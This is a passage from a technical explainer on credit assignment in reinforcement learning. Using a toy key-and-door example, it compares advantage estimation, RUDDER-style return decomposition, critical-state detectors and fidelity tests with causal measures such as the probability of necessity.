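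| Episode | True advantages (key, wave, door) | Luck | GAE estimates, λ = 0.9, exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A, reward 1 | 0.1, 0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.586, 0.54, 0.6 |
| Door A, reward 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.224, −0.36, −0.4 |
| Door B, reward 0 | 0.1, 0, −0.4 | 0 | −0.224, −0.36, −0.4 |

GAE gives the same estimates for both failures because it uses only the rewards and the values of the states the agent passed through, which are identical in the two cases. It therefore assigns −0.4 to both the best and the worst decision available at the door. The true advantages of these decisions differ, so they can distinguish good decisions from bad ones and from luck if they are known.

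Even then, blaming a failure on the step with the lowest advantage can be wrong, because every episode has such a step, whether or not it contains a mistake. In the twin, that step is the wave, which has an advantage of 0 and can't have caused anything. A more careful rule would report a step only if its advantage is clearly negative, and otherwise report the luck.

A negative advantage marks a poor decision, which may or may not have caused the failure. Suppose the agent leaves the key behind, which has an advantage of −0.1 whichever door it opens later, and then gets no reward. If it opened door A, the probability that leaving the key was necessary for the failure is between 0.75 and 1, by Tian and Pearl's formula. If it opened door B, the probability is 0, because opening door B with the key never gives a reward.

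A good decision can also cause a failure, as taking the key might have done in the failed twin. The probability that it did is 0 if a single draw decides whether door A succeeds with and without the key, 0.2 if the draws are independent, and 1 if door A succeeds without the key whenever it fails with it. Opening door A was certainly not necessary for the failure, since door B would have failed too.

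Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, describe the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the expected return. They take the idea of an effect from the statistical literature on treatments, compare the action with the agent's usual behaviour, and deliberately leave out counterfactuals. The advantage is therefore an average effect, and Li and colleagues point out that it can't capture what would have happened in a specific episode.

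### Learning advantages directly

To use the identity on a real agent, we need something close to the true advantages. The usual way is to learn values first and subtract. Pan and colleagues instead train a network to output a credit Â(s, a) for each action, with the condition that the credits in each state average to 0 under the policy. They meet the condition by subtracting the average from the network's raw output. Ignoring the discount, the network and a starting value V̂ then learn to make

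the average of (G − V̂(s₀) − Σₜ Â(sₜ, aₜ))²

as small as possible. The best solution is the true advantages, if the episodes come from the policy itself.

This resembles least-squares return decomposition, but the extra condition determines which of the equally good divisions is right. When the agent has the key, the credits for the two doors must cancel, so they are 0.4 and −0.4. The credits for taking and leaving the key are 0.1 and −0.1. Waving gets the same credit in every episode, close to 0 once the network has trained on enough of them, whereas GAE's estimate for waving changes with each outcome.

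Pan and colleagues compared estimated advantages with the true ones in a chain of 128 states, where the true advantages are easy to work out. At each state the agent goes up for a reward of 1 or down for a reward of 0, and both actions lead to the same next state. Direct estimation came close to the true advantages, while noise in later rewards distorted GAE's estimates, although GAE's policy was better early in training. On 49 Atari games, with the same network and training algorithm, direct estimation had the higher average score over training in 32 games and GAE in 10, with the other 7 too close to call.

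The method needs a term for luck when chance affects what follows an action and the episodes come from a different policy. In 2024 Pan and Schölkopf added this term as a credit B̂(s, a, s′) for each transition, which must average to 0 over the possible next states. To enforce this, they trained a second network to model the transitions. With the luck term, the identity holds exactly in every episode, whichever policy produced it. They proved that if the data include every possible transition, the true advantages are the only perfect fit.

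Given the records of experts and novices, RUDDER's predictor and the hindsight classifier both wrongly credited the experts' habit of waving. Suppose we fit the three terms to the same records, with coin flips as the policy to evaluate and a state at the door that records only the key. The fit gives waving 0 and door A 0.4, because experts who wave and novices who don't are equally successful at door A. If the state also records the wave, though, no record shows a player who waved and then opened door B. Many different credits for the wave then fit equally well, and the theorem no longer applies.

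Pan and Schölkopf tested the luck term on five simplified Atari games, with 20 runs of each. They compared direct estimation with the term, direct estimation without it, and a learner that used neither advantages nor luck. In Seaquest, when the learners looked eight steps ahead, direct estimation scored 839 with the term and 414 without it, and the third learner scored 14. The term helped in all three games with random transitions. It made no consistent difference in the two deterministic games, though it helped in one of them, Space Invaders, probably because the agent can't see everything in that game. Their 2026 version, tested on 47 full Atari games, had a typical score of 2.79 with the luck term and 1.75 without it.

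These results show that learners do better when they don't mistake luck for skill, but not that the amount of luck credited to a particular step is correct. Only the chain experiment compared the credits of individual actions with the truth, and its rewards involve no chance.

Pan and Schölkopf also suggest that single actions in Atari games tend to have little effect because the controls are fine-grained. If so, skill in such a game consists of many tiny advantages, and there may be no decisive step to find. A later section covers attempts to read advantages from language-model checkpoints, where the steps are much larger.

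### How much depends on a choice

Some researchers use action values to find the moments that matter most, without asking what the agent did there. They usually measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

importance(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The idea comes from research on agents that teach other agents. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor studied a teacher agent that could suggest actions only a limited number of times to a student agent learning Pac-Man or Mountain Car, a game about driving a car up a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it, so it made sense to save advice for the states where a wrong move would do the most harm.

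HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, uses the gap to choose video clips that summarise an agent's behaviour. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes their test of it, in which participants watched clips of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. Participants judged which agents were better more accurately from clips chosen by importance than from clips chosen in other ways. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) takes a related approach, treating a state as critical if one action is worth much more than the others. Participants saw the critical states of two Pong policies, one of which had trained for much longer.

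Both studies were mainly about how competent an agent is and whether to trust it. These are questions about the agent's policy, which is what HIGHLIGHTS summarises. Later work has used it in the same way. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compares HIGHLIGHTS clips with states sampled according to how often the agent meets them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for a tool that lets people search for an agent's faults by asking to see particular kinds of behaviour. None of these tests had participants identify which step caused a particular outcome.

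In the key episode, the gaps are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 at the choice about the key, 0 at the wave and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 at the doors. These gaps put the steps in the right order, but the gap is a property of the state, so it is 0.8 at the doors whichever one the agent opens. It shows where a choice could make a large difference to the expected return, but not whether the agent chose well or whether its choice decided the result. In the failed twin, for example, the largest gap is at the doors, where the agent made its best decision.

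The gap also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agent could throw the key away instead of waving, which would cut its expected return from 0.4 to 0.2. The gap at that step would rise from 0 to 0.2, as large as at the choice about the key, even if the agent would never throw the key away. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes work that compares the preferred action with the second-best instead of the worst. With that comparison, the gap here would still be 0, but it would also be 0 in a state with two equally good moves and a disastrous third.

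The gap remains useful after training. An agent that always takes the best action has an advantage of 0 at every step, a problem which a later section discusses, but the gap at the doors would still be 0.8.

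## Have return predictors explained trained agents in practice?

RUDDER's developers wanted it to explain behaviour as well as speed up training. In a 2020 workshop talk, *XAI and Strategy Extraction via Reward Redistribution*, Sepp Hochreiter argued that people understand a strategy best when they can evaluate each action immediately, with no hidden consequences later. An optimal reward redistribution has this property because it leaves no reward delayed.

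The original RUDDER was hard to use to explain trained agents. Its network's predicted return often changes only slightly from one event to the next, and a reader would have to look through many episodes to find the steps that recur. An extension, Align-RUDDER, makes the recurring steps visible.

### What successful episodes have in common

Biologists line up the protein sequences of different species to find the stretches that evolution has preserved. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, do the same with successful demonstrations, in five steps:

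1. Turn each demonstration into a sequence of events. An event is a cluster of similar changes between one state and the next. The method ignores the actions themselves.
2. Set the scores for matching events. Matching event i with itself scores 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is its relative frequency in the demonstrations, so rare events count for more. Matching two different events scores a constant, usually a small negative number.
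3. Align the demonstrations, with gaps where necessary, so that the total of the pairwise scores is as high as possible.
4. Build a profile, a table that gives each event a score at each position. An event that most demonstrations have at the same position scores highly there.
5. Align a new episode with the profile one step at a time. The share of step t is proportional to S(first t steps) − S(first t − 1 steps), where S is the alignment score. As in RUDDER, a correction at the end makes the shares add up to the return.

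The main test was a task in the video game Minecraft, where a player must gather materials and make a series of better tools before mining a diamond. The demonstrations were the 10 human episodes that reached a diamond fastest. Clustering produced 19 kinds of event, each a change in the player's inventory, such as gaining a log. The alignment then produced 31 sub-tasks. Agents trained on these sub-tasks obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, which would mean a success rate of about 80% on each sub-task if they were independent and equally hard.

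The extracted strategy is easy to read. It leaves out collecting dirt, which anyone who digs will do. The developers were surprised that it also leaves out torches, but most of the experts worked in near-total darkness without them. A reader can align a failed player's episode with the profile to see where it departed from the experts' strategy.

The method has several reported limits. Alignment works poorly with many more than 20 kinds of event, but clustering them too coarsely can merge events that matter. Demonstrations that are aligned together must share a strategy, so if there are several strategies, each needs at least two demonstrations. If the alignment fails, most of the return stays in the correction at the end. The strategy also inherits the experts' biases.

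Even a perfect alignment shows what successful episodes have in common, not what one episode's outcome depended on. Suppose that one of the ten players lit a torch just in time to avoid walking into lava. That player needed the torch to get the diamond, but it would hardly register in the profile, because the other nine didn't need one. The profile can also include steps that didn't matter. If every expert in the key example waves, and the state records the wave, the profile will include waving as part of the strategy, even if failed players waved just as often, because the alignment uses only successes.

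### Finding the critical steps in an agent's own episodes

Other researchers start from the episodes of the agent they want to explain, including its failures. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, train a model to predict the final result of an episode from its states and actions. A recurrent network summarises the episode up to each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then turns each summary into a number fₜ. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The prediction is a weighted sum:

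predicted result = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weight wₜ is the importance of step t. When the result is a win or a loss, each outcome has its own set of weights.

The basic version uses the same weights for every episode. This would make sense in the key example, where the second step is always the choice about waving, but in Pong the fortieth frame may be a difficult return in one episode and a moment of waiting in another. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues suggest either looking for steps that correlate strongly with the generally important ones or using a small network to set the weights for each episode.

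Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and on two games between simulated robots: You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout. In Pong games that the agent won, EDGE highlighted the moments when the agent hit the ball. In games it lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. But a player loses a point in Pong by missing the ball, and whatever put the agent out of position happened earlier. A return predictor can be expected to highlight the moment when the result becomes obvious.

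The Deep State Identifier, which Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needs only videos and their returns, with no record of the actions. It trains a return predictor together with a detector that gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. The training has three objectives: the high-scoring frames should be enough to predict the return, they should be as few as possible, and the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it. The last objective helps with the problem of explaining away. If the frame in which the agent takes the key had a low score, it could still help predict the return, so this objective pushes the detector to score it highly even when a later frame also shows the key.

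Liu and colleagues tested this on a task much like the key episode, in which an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach a ball. The detector's average confidence, as a percentage, was as follows:

| Moment | Confidence that it is critical |
|---|---|
| Ordinary movement before taking the key | 50 |
| Opening an unlocked door without the key | 67 |
| Picking up the key | 78 |
| Opening an unlocked door with the key | 81 |
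| Opening the locked door | 88 |

The scores matched the frames that Liu and colleagues had labelled as critical with an F1 of 80%, a measure that combines the share of flagged frames that are correct with the share of critical frames found. This is one of the few direct checks of whether the steps a method picks out match labels, although the labels came from the researchers' intuition, not a causal test.

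In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the return with the identity of the policy and trained the system to tell two policies apart. Both policies reached the goal, but one always entered a wrong room after taking the key, and the detector highlighted the frames in that room. This shows that the detector finds whatever best predicts the label. When the label is the return, that can include a habit that accompanies success without causing it, as waving did among the experts.

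Saulières groups EDGE with the Deep State Identifier because both first learn a model from data, while other methods in the category use the environment's own functions to find the important actions. EDGE needed 21,500 to 31,900 training episodes for each of its three main games. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) object that such an explanation isn't part of the agent and can't come from a single episode.

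One agent combines a neural network with a small memory of particular states, and uses a credit signal, the TD error, to build its explanations. The larger the TD error, the more strongly the memory adapts towards the current state. After training, the agent does a test run, and the explanation lists the memories that contributed more than half of a value estimate, with the actions taken there. In a grid world and a car-driving task, the lists were short and included the main turning points. But a large TD error means that the network's estimate for a state was far from what followed, which need not mean that the agent's choice there mattered. For example, a state that leads to a random reward keeps producing large errors whatever the agent does.

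### Masking the agent's actions

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, don't use a return predictor. They blame EDGE's weaknesses partly on errors in its predictions and on the difficulty of modelling long episodes. StateMask instead trains a second network, the mask, which watches the agent play. At each step, the mask either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a random different one. Training aims to minimise

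|expected return with the mask − expected return without it|

while the mask replaces as many actions as it can. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves it alone.

Over ten games, including Pong, Connect 4 and StarCraft II, StateMask's masking changed the expected return by 5% on average and by 15% at most. In one Connect 4 game, the mask marked the opening move and the last two moves as important. Cheng and colleagues also showed videos of Kick-And-Defend to 41 people and asked which method's highlights best matched their intuition. Of the 41, 71% chose StateMask for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. The survey measured whether the highlights looked plausible, and plausible highlights can still be wrong.

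In the key example, StateMask marks no step as important. The agent chooses each action by coin flip, and the opposite of a random choice is also random, so the mask can replace every action and leave the expected return at 0.3. Yet opening door A was necessary for the reward we want to explain. Now suppose a trained agent always takes the key, always waves and always opens door A, for an expected return of 0.8. Replacing the key choice would cut this to 0.2, replacing the door choice would cut it to 0, and replacing the wave would change nothing, so the mask would replace only the wave.

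StateMask finds where a policy does better than random behaviour, which helps describe a skilled agent. Its importance score, like the gap between action values, depends only on the state, so a win and an unlucky loss that pass through the same states get the same scores. Cheng and colleagues add that the mask can miss important steps when good and bad steps in the same episode cancel out.

Much of the later work puts these methods to practical use. *RICE* (2024) simplifies StateMask's training by giving the mask a bonus for each action it replaces. It then trains the agent further, using the most important state in an episode as a starting point. *MAGIC-MASK* extends masking to groups of agents that share what they learn about masked states. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reuses EDGE's Gaussian process to defend agents against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants to make an agent misbehave.

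### Testing an explanation by changing actions

Nobody knows the true critical steps in most games, so researchers test an explanation by changing the agent's actions at the steps it names. Guo and colleagues' fidelity test takes the K most important steps in an episode and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the recorded actions up to the start of the run and substitutes random actions during it, then lets the agent's policy finish the game. The score is

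log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in the final reward and d_max the largest possible change. A lower score is better, because it means that changing a short run made a large difference. Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign, so a higher score is better in their results. EDGE beat its rivals in all three of Guo and colleagues' main games, and StateMask beat EDGE in all the games that Cheng and colleagues report in their main results.

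Unlike a prediction, this test intervenes on the episode, so a habit that merely accompanies success should gain nothing from it. But the result depends on how the test carries out the intervention. The key episode shows how much, if we change one step at a time and calculate the probability that the reward disappears:

| Replacement action | Rest of the episode | Taking the key | Waving | Opening door A |
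|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of the two | Agent's policy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The other action | Agent's policy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The other action | Recorded actions, new chance draws | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The other action | Recorded actions, same chance draws | 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row follows Guo and colleagues' procedure, which doesn't distinguish the wave from the door. This agent would act randomly at the door anyway. The 0.6 for the wave comes only from the new random draws that follow it. Only the last row is the probability of necessity.

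Well-trained agents vary less than this one, so letting them finish the game adds less noise. But they can recover from a bad action, for example by going back for the key, and the test would then give a low score to a step that the recorded success depended on.

The score also ignores the direction of the change. When an agent waves while holding the key, it gets a reward in 40% of episodes, and a replay from that point changes the result 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The gains and losses are equally common and would cancel, but the score uses their absolute sizes, which can't. We could correct this with a simple control, replaying the episode from the same point without changing the action and comparing the two results. In the key episode, the differences in expected reward would then equal the average effects of the three choices (0.2, 0 and 0.8), which still don't show what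 made the difference in this particular run.

Changing several steps together can also hide which ones mattered. If an explanation named the wave and the door, changing both would always lose the reward, and half the credit would go to a step that did nothing. The score penalises longer runs, but this can favour a short run with little effect. In a game of 200 steps, a 2-step run that changes the reward by 10% of the maximum scores log(0.01/0.1) = log 0.1. A 20-step run that changes it by 90% scores log(0.1/0.9) = log 0.11, which is slightly worse. Guo and colleagues list a more rigorous fidelity test as future work.

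They also used a separate test that attacks the agent in new games. They found the 30 steps that an explanation most often named across 2,000 wins, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. Liu and colleagues followed the same protocol for Pong:

| Method that chose the 30 steps | Change in the win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| RUDDER | −20 |
| Attention in a recurrent network | −25 |
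| EDGE | −65 |
| Deep State Identifier, trained on one policy | −78 |
| Deep State Identifier, trained on several policies | −86 |

RUDDER came last here, although its predictor was accurate: the supplement to *EDGE* reports an average error of 0.012 for its predictions of the result in Pong. The attention model and EDGE both predicted 99.9% of the results correctly, but the attack based on EDGE did more than twice as much damage as the one based on the attention model. A predictor can therefore be almost perfect and still be poor at identifying which actions matter.

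As a baseline, Liu and colleagues attacked 30 randomly chosen frames, which lowered the win rate by about 50 to 63 points, depending on the policy. If these figures are comparable with the table, EDGE's choices in Pong were only slightly better than random and RUDDER's were much worse, but the experiments may differ in other ways, so the ranking is uncertain. Explanations also don't transfer easily between policies. When the Deep State Identifier was trained on one policy and tested on policies it had not seen, attacking the frames it chose lowered the win rate by 31 to 40 points, less than attacking random frames. When it was trained on several policies, the drop was 77 to 85 points.

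Results for one method can also vary greatly between papers. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the agent lost 35 points under the EDGE-based attack in Guo and colleagues' experiment and less than 3 in Cheng and colleagues'. Cheng and colleagues changed 10% of the steps instead of 30 steps, and they used the absolute values of EDGE's weights, which could affect which steps were chosen. A fair comparison of explainers by such attacks would run them all under the same conditions, with random steps as a control.

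Guo and colleagues came closest to a but-for test with their method for repairing agents. They replayed each lost game up to ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps, and recorded the actions that led to a win. The agent then used those actions whenever it met nearly the same state. Its win rate rose by 1.2 to 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.9 for repairs based on RUDDER. Each replay that ends in a win suggests the agent could have avoided the loss at those steps. But without also replaying the original actions, we can't tell whether the agent would have won anyway with different luck.

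### Forecasts of future rewards

Temporal Reward Decomposition also splits up a predicted return, but into the rewards that the agent expects at each of the next several steps. These rewards add up to the single action value that they replace.

When the agent takes the key in our example, the list is 0 for that step, 0 for the wave and 0.4 for the door. This kind of list can help explain why an agent prefers one action to another, for instance because the agent expects a small reward soon rather than a large one later. But the list is the same whether or not the reward arrives. The 0.4 is the reward expected at the third step, not that step's contribution to it, and most of that expected reward depends on the choice the agent has just made about the key.

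## Where do training credit and causal responsibility come apart?

Better predictors or tests might remove some of the failures in those experiments. But training credit and causal responsibility differ even when every estimate is exact. We can see how they differ in the key episode, where we know all the probabilities.

### A fully trained agent earns no credit

The agent in the key episode flips a coin for each choice. Suppose training has turned it into an agent that always takes the key, waves and opens door A. It gets the reward, so the record of the episode looks exactly the same as before.

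The advantages are now all 0. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, the state's value equals that action's value, so taking the key gets an advantage of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The hindsight credits are also 0, because the agent was certain to take the key whatever the outcome, and 1 − 1/1 = 0.

RUDDER's forecast is 0.8 after the first action and stays there until the agent receives the reward at the door. The shares are therefore 0.8, 0 and 0, with a correction of 0.2. Taking the key gets 0.8 only because it comes first. If the agent waved before taking the key, waving would get 0.8 and taking the key would get 0.

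The probabilities of necessity are still 0.75 to 1 for the key and 1 for door A, because they depend on what the agent did and how the doors work, not on how likely the agent was to do it.

Credit fades gradually during training. If the agent takes the key with probability p, and opens door A with probability q when it has the key, the advantages are

taking the key: (1 − p)(0.8q − 0.2)
opening door A: 0.8(1 − q)

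Here is what happens to the same recorded episode as p and q rise together:

| p and q | Advantage of the key | Advantage of door A | RUDDER's share for the key | RUDDER's share for door A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The key's advantage can also be negative. Early in training, an agent might take the key half the time but open door A with it only 10% of the time, which makes the key's advantage 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.2) = −0.06. An agent with these habits would do better on average without the key, but in an episode where it did open door A, the key was probably necessary for the reward.

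Credit can also change while performance stays the same. Pignatelli and colleagues describe measurements on several Atari games in which the difference in value between the best action and another action changed sharply while the agent's expected return stayed constant. Two versions of an agent that play equally well could therefore yield different explanations of the same game.

For learning, it makes sense that credit vanishes, because there is nothing left to improve. A learner could use action values instead, which stay at 0.8, but all three steps would get 0.8, including the wave. Measures based on information vanish as well. The distributional advantage, which Pignatelli and colleagues think contains elements of causality, measures how much knowing the action changes the probabilities of the possible returns:

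D(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s, a) ln[P(z | s, a)/P(z | s)]

For door A, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.33 when the agent flips a coin. It is 0 when the agent always opens door A, because observers learn nothing from seeing an action they already knew the agent would take.

However, a credit of 0 doesn't mean that the action was good, because credit relative to the agent's own policy can't reveal a mistake that the agent always makes. Consider an agent that always takes the key and always opens door B. It never gets a reward, so its expected return is 0 at every step, and every advantage and the luck are also 0. Door A would have given it a reward four times in five, so the probability that opening door B was necessary for the failure is 0.8.

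### Different credits can teach the same policy

Reward shaping can go wrong if developers choose the extra rewards badly. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cite an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for heading towards its goal but not penalized for heading away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. They give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

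F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bicycle agent would then lose the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moved away again. Additions of this form never change which policies are optimal. Any other addition might, unless we know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

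Without discounting, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel when we sum the shaping rewards over an episode. If the first and last states have a potential of 0, the return stays the same and shaping only moves reward between steps. For this reason, Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of reward redistribution.

Suppose we give the state just after the choice about the key a potential of −0.3, whether or not the agent took it, and every other state 0. This takes 0.3 from the key step and gives it to the next step, whatever the agent does there. Starting from RUDDER's shares for the original coin-flipping agent, we get:

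| Item | RUDDER's share | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Waving | 0 | 0.3 |
| Opening door A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Waving now gets three times as much as taking the key. The agent learns nothing false from this, because not waving gets 0.3 as well. Klassen shows that for any policy, the new action values and state values are

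Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)
V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The potential depends only on the state, so it cancels when we subtract the state's value from the action's value, and the advantages don't change. But anyone reading the shares as an explanation of this episode would conclude that waving mattered more than anything except the door.

The TD error is a shaped reward, with the critic's forecast as the potential. This holds for any critic that forecasts 0 once the episode is over, even if its other forecasts are wrong. Suppose a critic is exact except that it overrates the state after a wave, at 0.9 instead of 0.4. The TD errors in our episode are 0.1 for the key, 0.5 for the wave and 0.1 for the door. A learner that maximises the sum of these errors will still find the best policy, because the overrating adds 0.5 to the error for the wave and subtracts 0.5 from the error for the door.

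RUDDER's condition for an optimal redistribution requires that the agent expect no further reward once it has chosen about the key. Our move breaks this condition because it leaves the agent expecting another 0.3. For a given policy, the condition determines the expected share of every step after the first. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose it because it speeds up learning, and it also gives the trained agent's key 0.8 and its door nothing. An agent can learn the right policy even if the shares don't meet the condition, so its success in training is no evidence that they do.

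### Help and harm cancel out

Training credit for the key averages over both doors, while responsibility concerns only the door the agent opened. The average combines opposite effects, because the key helps at door A and hurts at door B. If a single draw decides whether door A gives a reward with and without the key, taking the key has a 0.3 chance of turning a failure into a success at door A and a 0.1 chance of turning a success into a failure at door B. Its average effect is therefore 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

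If the two chances were equal, the credit would disappear. Suppose that door B gives the reward 60% of the time without the key instead of 20%. The expected return without the key is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, the same as with it. Taking the key now has an advantage and a hindsight credit of 0, just like waving. But door A has not changed, so the probability that the key was necessary in our episode is still between 0.75 and 1.

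More information about what happened next can help. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish methods that describe the future through the policy the agent will follow from hindsight methods, which use what actually followed. They find that hindsight methods use only some features of that future, such as the final state or the return. Conditioning on the return doesn't help here because rewards are equally common with and without the key.

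The same averaging can be useful in training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that their method rewards a human expert's important actions even in episodes that end badly, because the actions that spoiled the result get negative shares. Taking the key still earns 0.4 when the agent fails at door B, so the learner can still learn that it is worthwhile. But the 0.4 doesn't explain the failure, because it is a share of a reward the agent never received.

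### Shares add up, but necessities don't

The probabilities of necessity in the key episode add up to more than the return, and the gap grows with the number of steps an outcome needs. Schubert argues that all the actions in a sequence should get equal credit if each is strictly necessary for the outcome. Return decomposition can be far from equal credit, as a combination lock shows.

Suppose the lock has three digits with ten options each, and the agent guesses at random. It gets a reward of 1 if all three are right. In an episode where it succeeds, its chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1:

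| Correct digit | RUDDER's share, with the starting value set apart | Hindsight credit | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The third digit gets a hundred times the share of the first, although the lock would have stayed shut if either had been wrong. The advantages equal these shares. Hindsight credits don't have to add up to the return, so they can be equal for all the digits, as Schubert wants. But they still depend on the policy. If the agent learned to get each digit right 90% of the time, every digit's credit would fall to 0.1.

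Failures can be even more misleading. Suppose the agent gets the first digit wrong and the other two right. The forecast drops from 0.001 to 0 and stays there, so the only mistake in the episode gets a share of −0.001, even though the lock would have opened if the first digit had been right.

Shares can also be too high. Suppose an agent independently picks up each of two identical keys with probability 1/2, and either key opens a door that always leads to a reward. Its chance of the reward is 0.75 at the start. If it takes both keys, the first raises the forecast to 1 and gets a share of 0.25, while the second gets 0. Neither key was necessary, because the other would have opened the door. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each key a responsibility of 1/2.

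Credit shares that add up to the original reward are safe to use as rewards for learning, but necessity scores are not. If each indispensable step earned a reward of 1, a route with ten such steps would earn 10 and a route with two would earn 2, although both lead to the same original reward of 1. The agent would learn to prefer long plans that any single mistake could ruin.

### Can a different comparison close the gap?

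We can keep credit from vanishing by measuring it against a fixed reference policy instead of the agent's own. The reference could be coin flips, an earlier version of the agent, or a competent human. StateMask's random replacement actions work similarly. Shapley methods, which a later section covers, also need a chosen baseline.

This helps answer questions about what sets an agent apart, such as what it learned in training or where it does better than the previous version. It doesn't give a single answer, though, because the credits depend on the reference. Even with coin flips, we have to decide whether the agent also flips coins after the step in question or goes back to its own policy. For the fully trained agent's successful episode, the results are:

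| What we compare the action with | Taking the key | Waving | Opening door A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips at every step | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A coin flip at this step, then the agent's policy | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The other action at this step, then the agent's policy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

Responsibility also depends on this choice. The key has only one alternative, but a wrong digit in the lock has nine, and only one of those would have opened it. Anyone who calls a step necessary must therefore also say what would have replaced it.

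Another reply is to compare credits only within a state, between the action the agent took and one it could have taken. This deals with shaping, because the potential is the same for both actions and cancels. After we moved 0.3 to the second step, waving and not waving both got 0.3, so the difference was 0. But we have to compare action values rather than immediate shares. With the critic that overrated the wave, the TD error was 0.5 for waving and would have been 0 for not waving. We can see that the two were equally good only when we include the later loss at the door.

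Comparing actions within a state shows whether the agent had a better option at that point, and by how much. For the fully trained agent, these comparisons also give lower limits on the two probabilities of necessity. The differences in the fourth row of the table are 0.6 for the key and 0.8 for the door, and dividing each by the 0.8 chance of success gives limits of 0.75 and 1. This works because the agent no longer varies its later choices, so there is only one future to average over after it takes the key. Without the key, both doors are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent would have opened.

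In other environments, an agent that left the key behind might go back for it. The difference would then be small, even though the recorded success depended on the key.

Both replies need the values of actions that the trained agent never takes, and its own episodes contain no information about them. Older episodes may not contain enough either. Pignatelli and colleagues note that common training algorithms stop exploring after finding a few of the optimal ways to act, which leaves the values of the alternatives inaccurate. Someone with a simulator can make the agent leave the key and see what happens, but this isn't possible with only the agent's logs.

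One can also defend credit relative to the agent's own policy as what a developer wants. A developer deciding what to change in training can rightly ignore steps where the agent already takes the best action every time. The same credit also shows where an episode departed from the agent's usual behaviour. If the agent opens door A 95% of the time when it has the key, its expected return at the doors is 0.76. In the rare episode where it opens door B, that step has an advantage of −0.76, which identifies it as the mistake.

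But training credit isn't enough for a user who wants to know whether the agent would have succeeded without a particular step, or for an investigator who wants to know what caused an accident. The developer also needs a different measure when the agent's usual behaviour is the problem. For the agent that always opens door B, the advantage of that choice is 0, because advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. The same choice scores −0.4 against a coin flip between the doors and −0.8 against door A.

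## Can credit assignment be rebuilt to follow causes?

To explain a finished episode, we need to compare it with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same circumstances. Some credit methods try to make that comparison directly. They differ mainly in which circumstances they hold fixed.

### Removing luck from the credit

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* introduces its method with the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. Ordinary policy-gradient credit reinforces everything Alice did. Subtracting the value of the state hardly helps, because before the game Alice could only assume that Megan was average and that their team had an even chance of winning. After the game she knows how good Megan is, and because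 her own actions didn't affect Megan's skill, she can compare the result with what a team that includes Megan should expect. That expected result is close to a win, so Alice's credit is close to 0.

The method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), uses the formula

credit = Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

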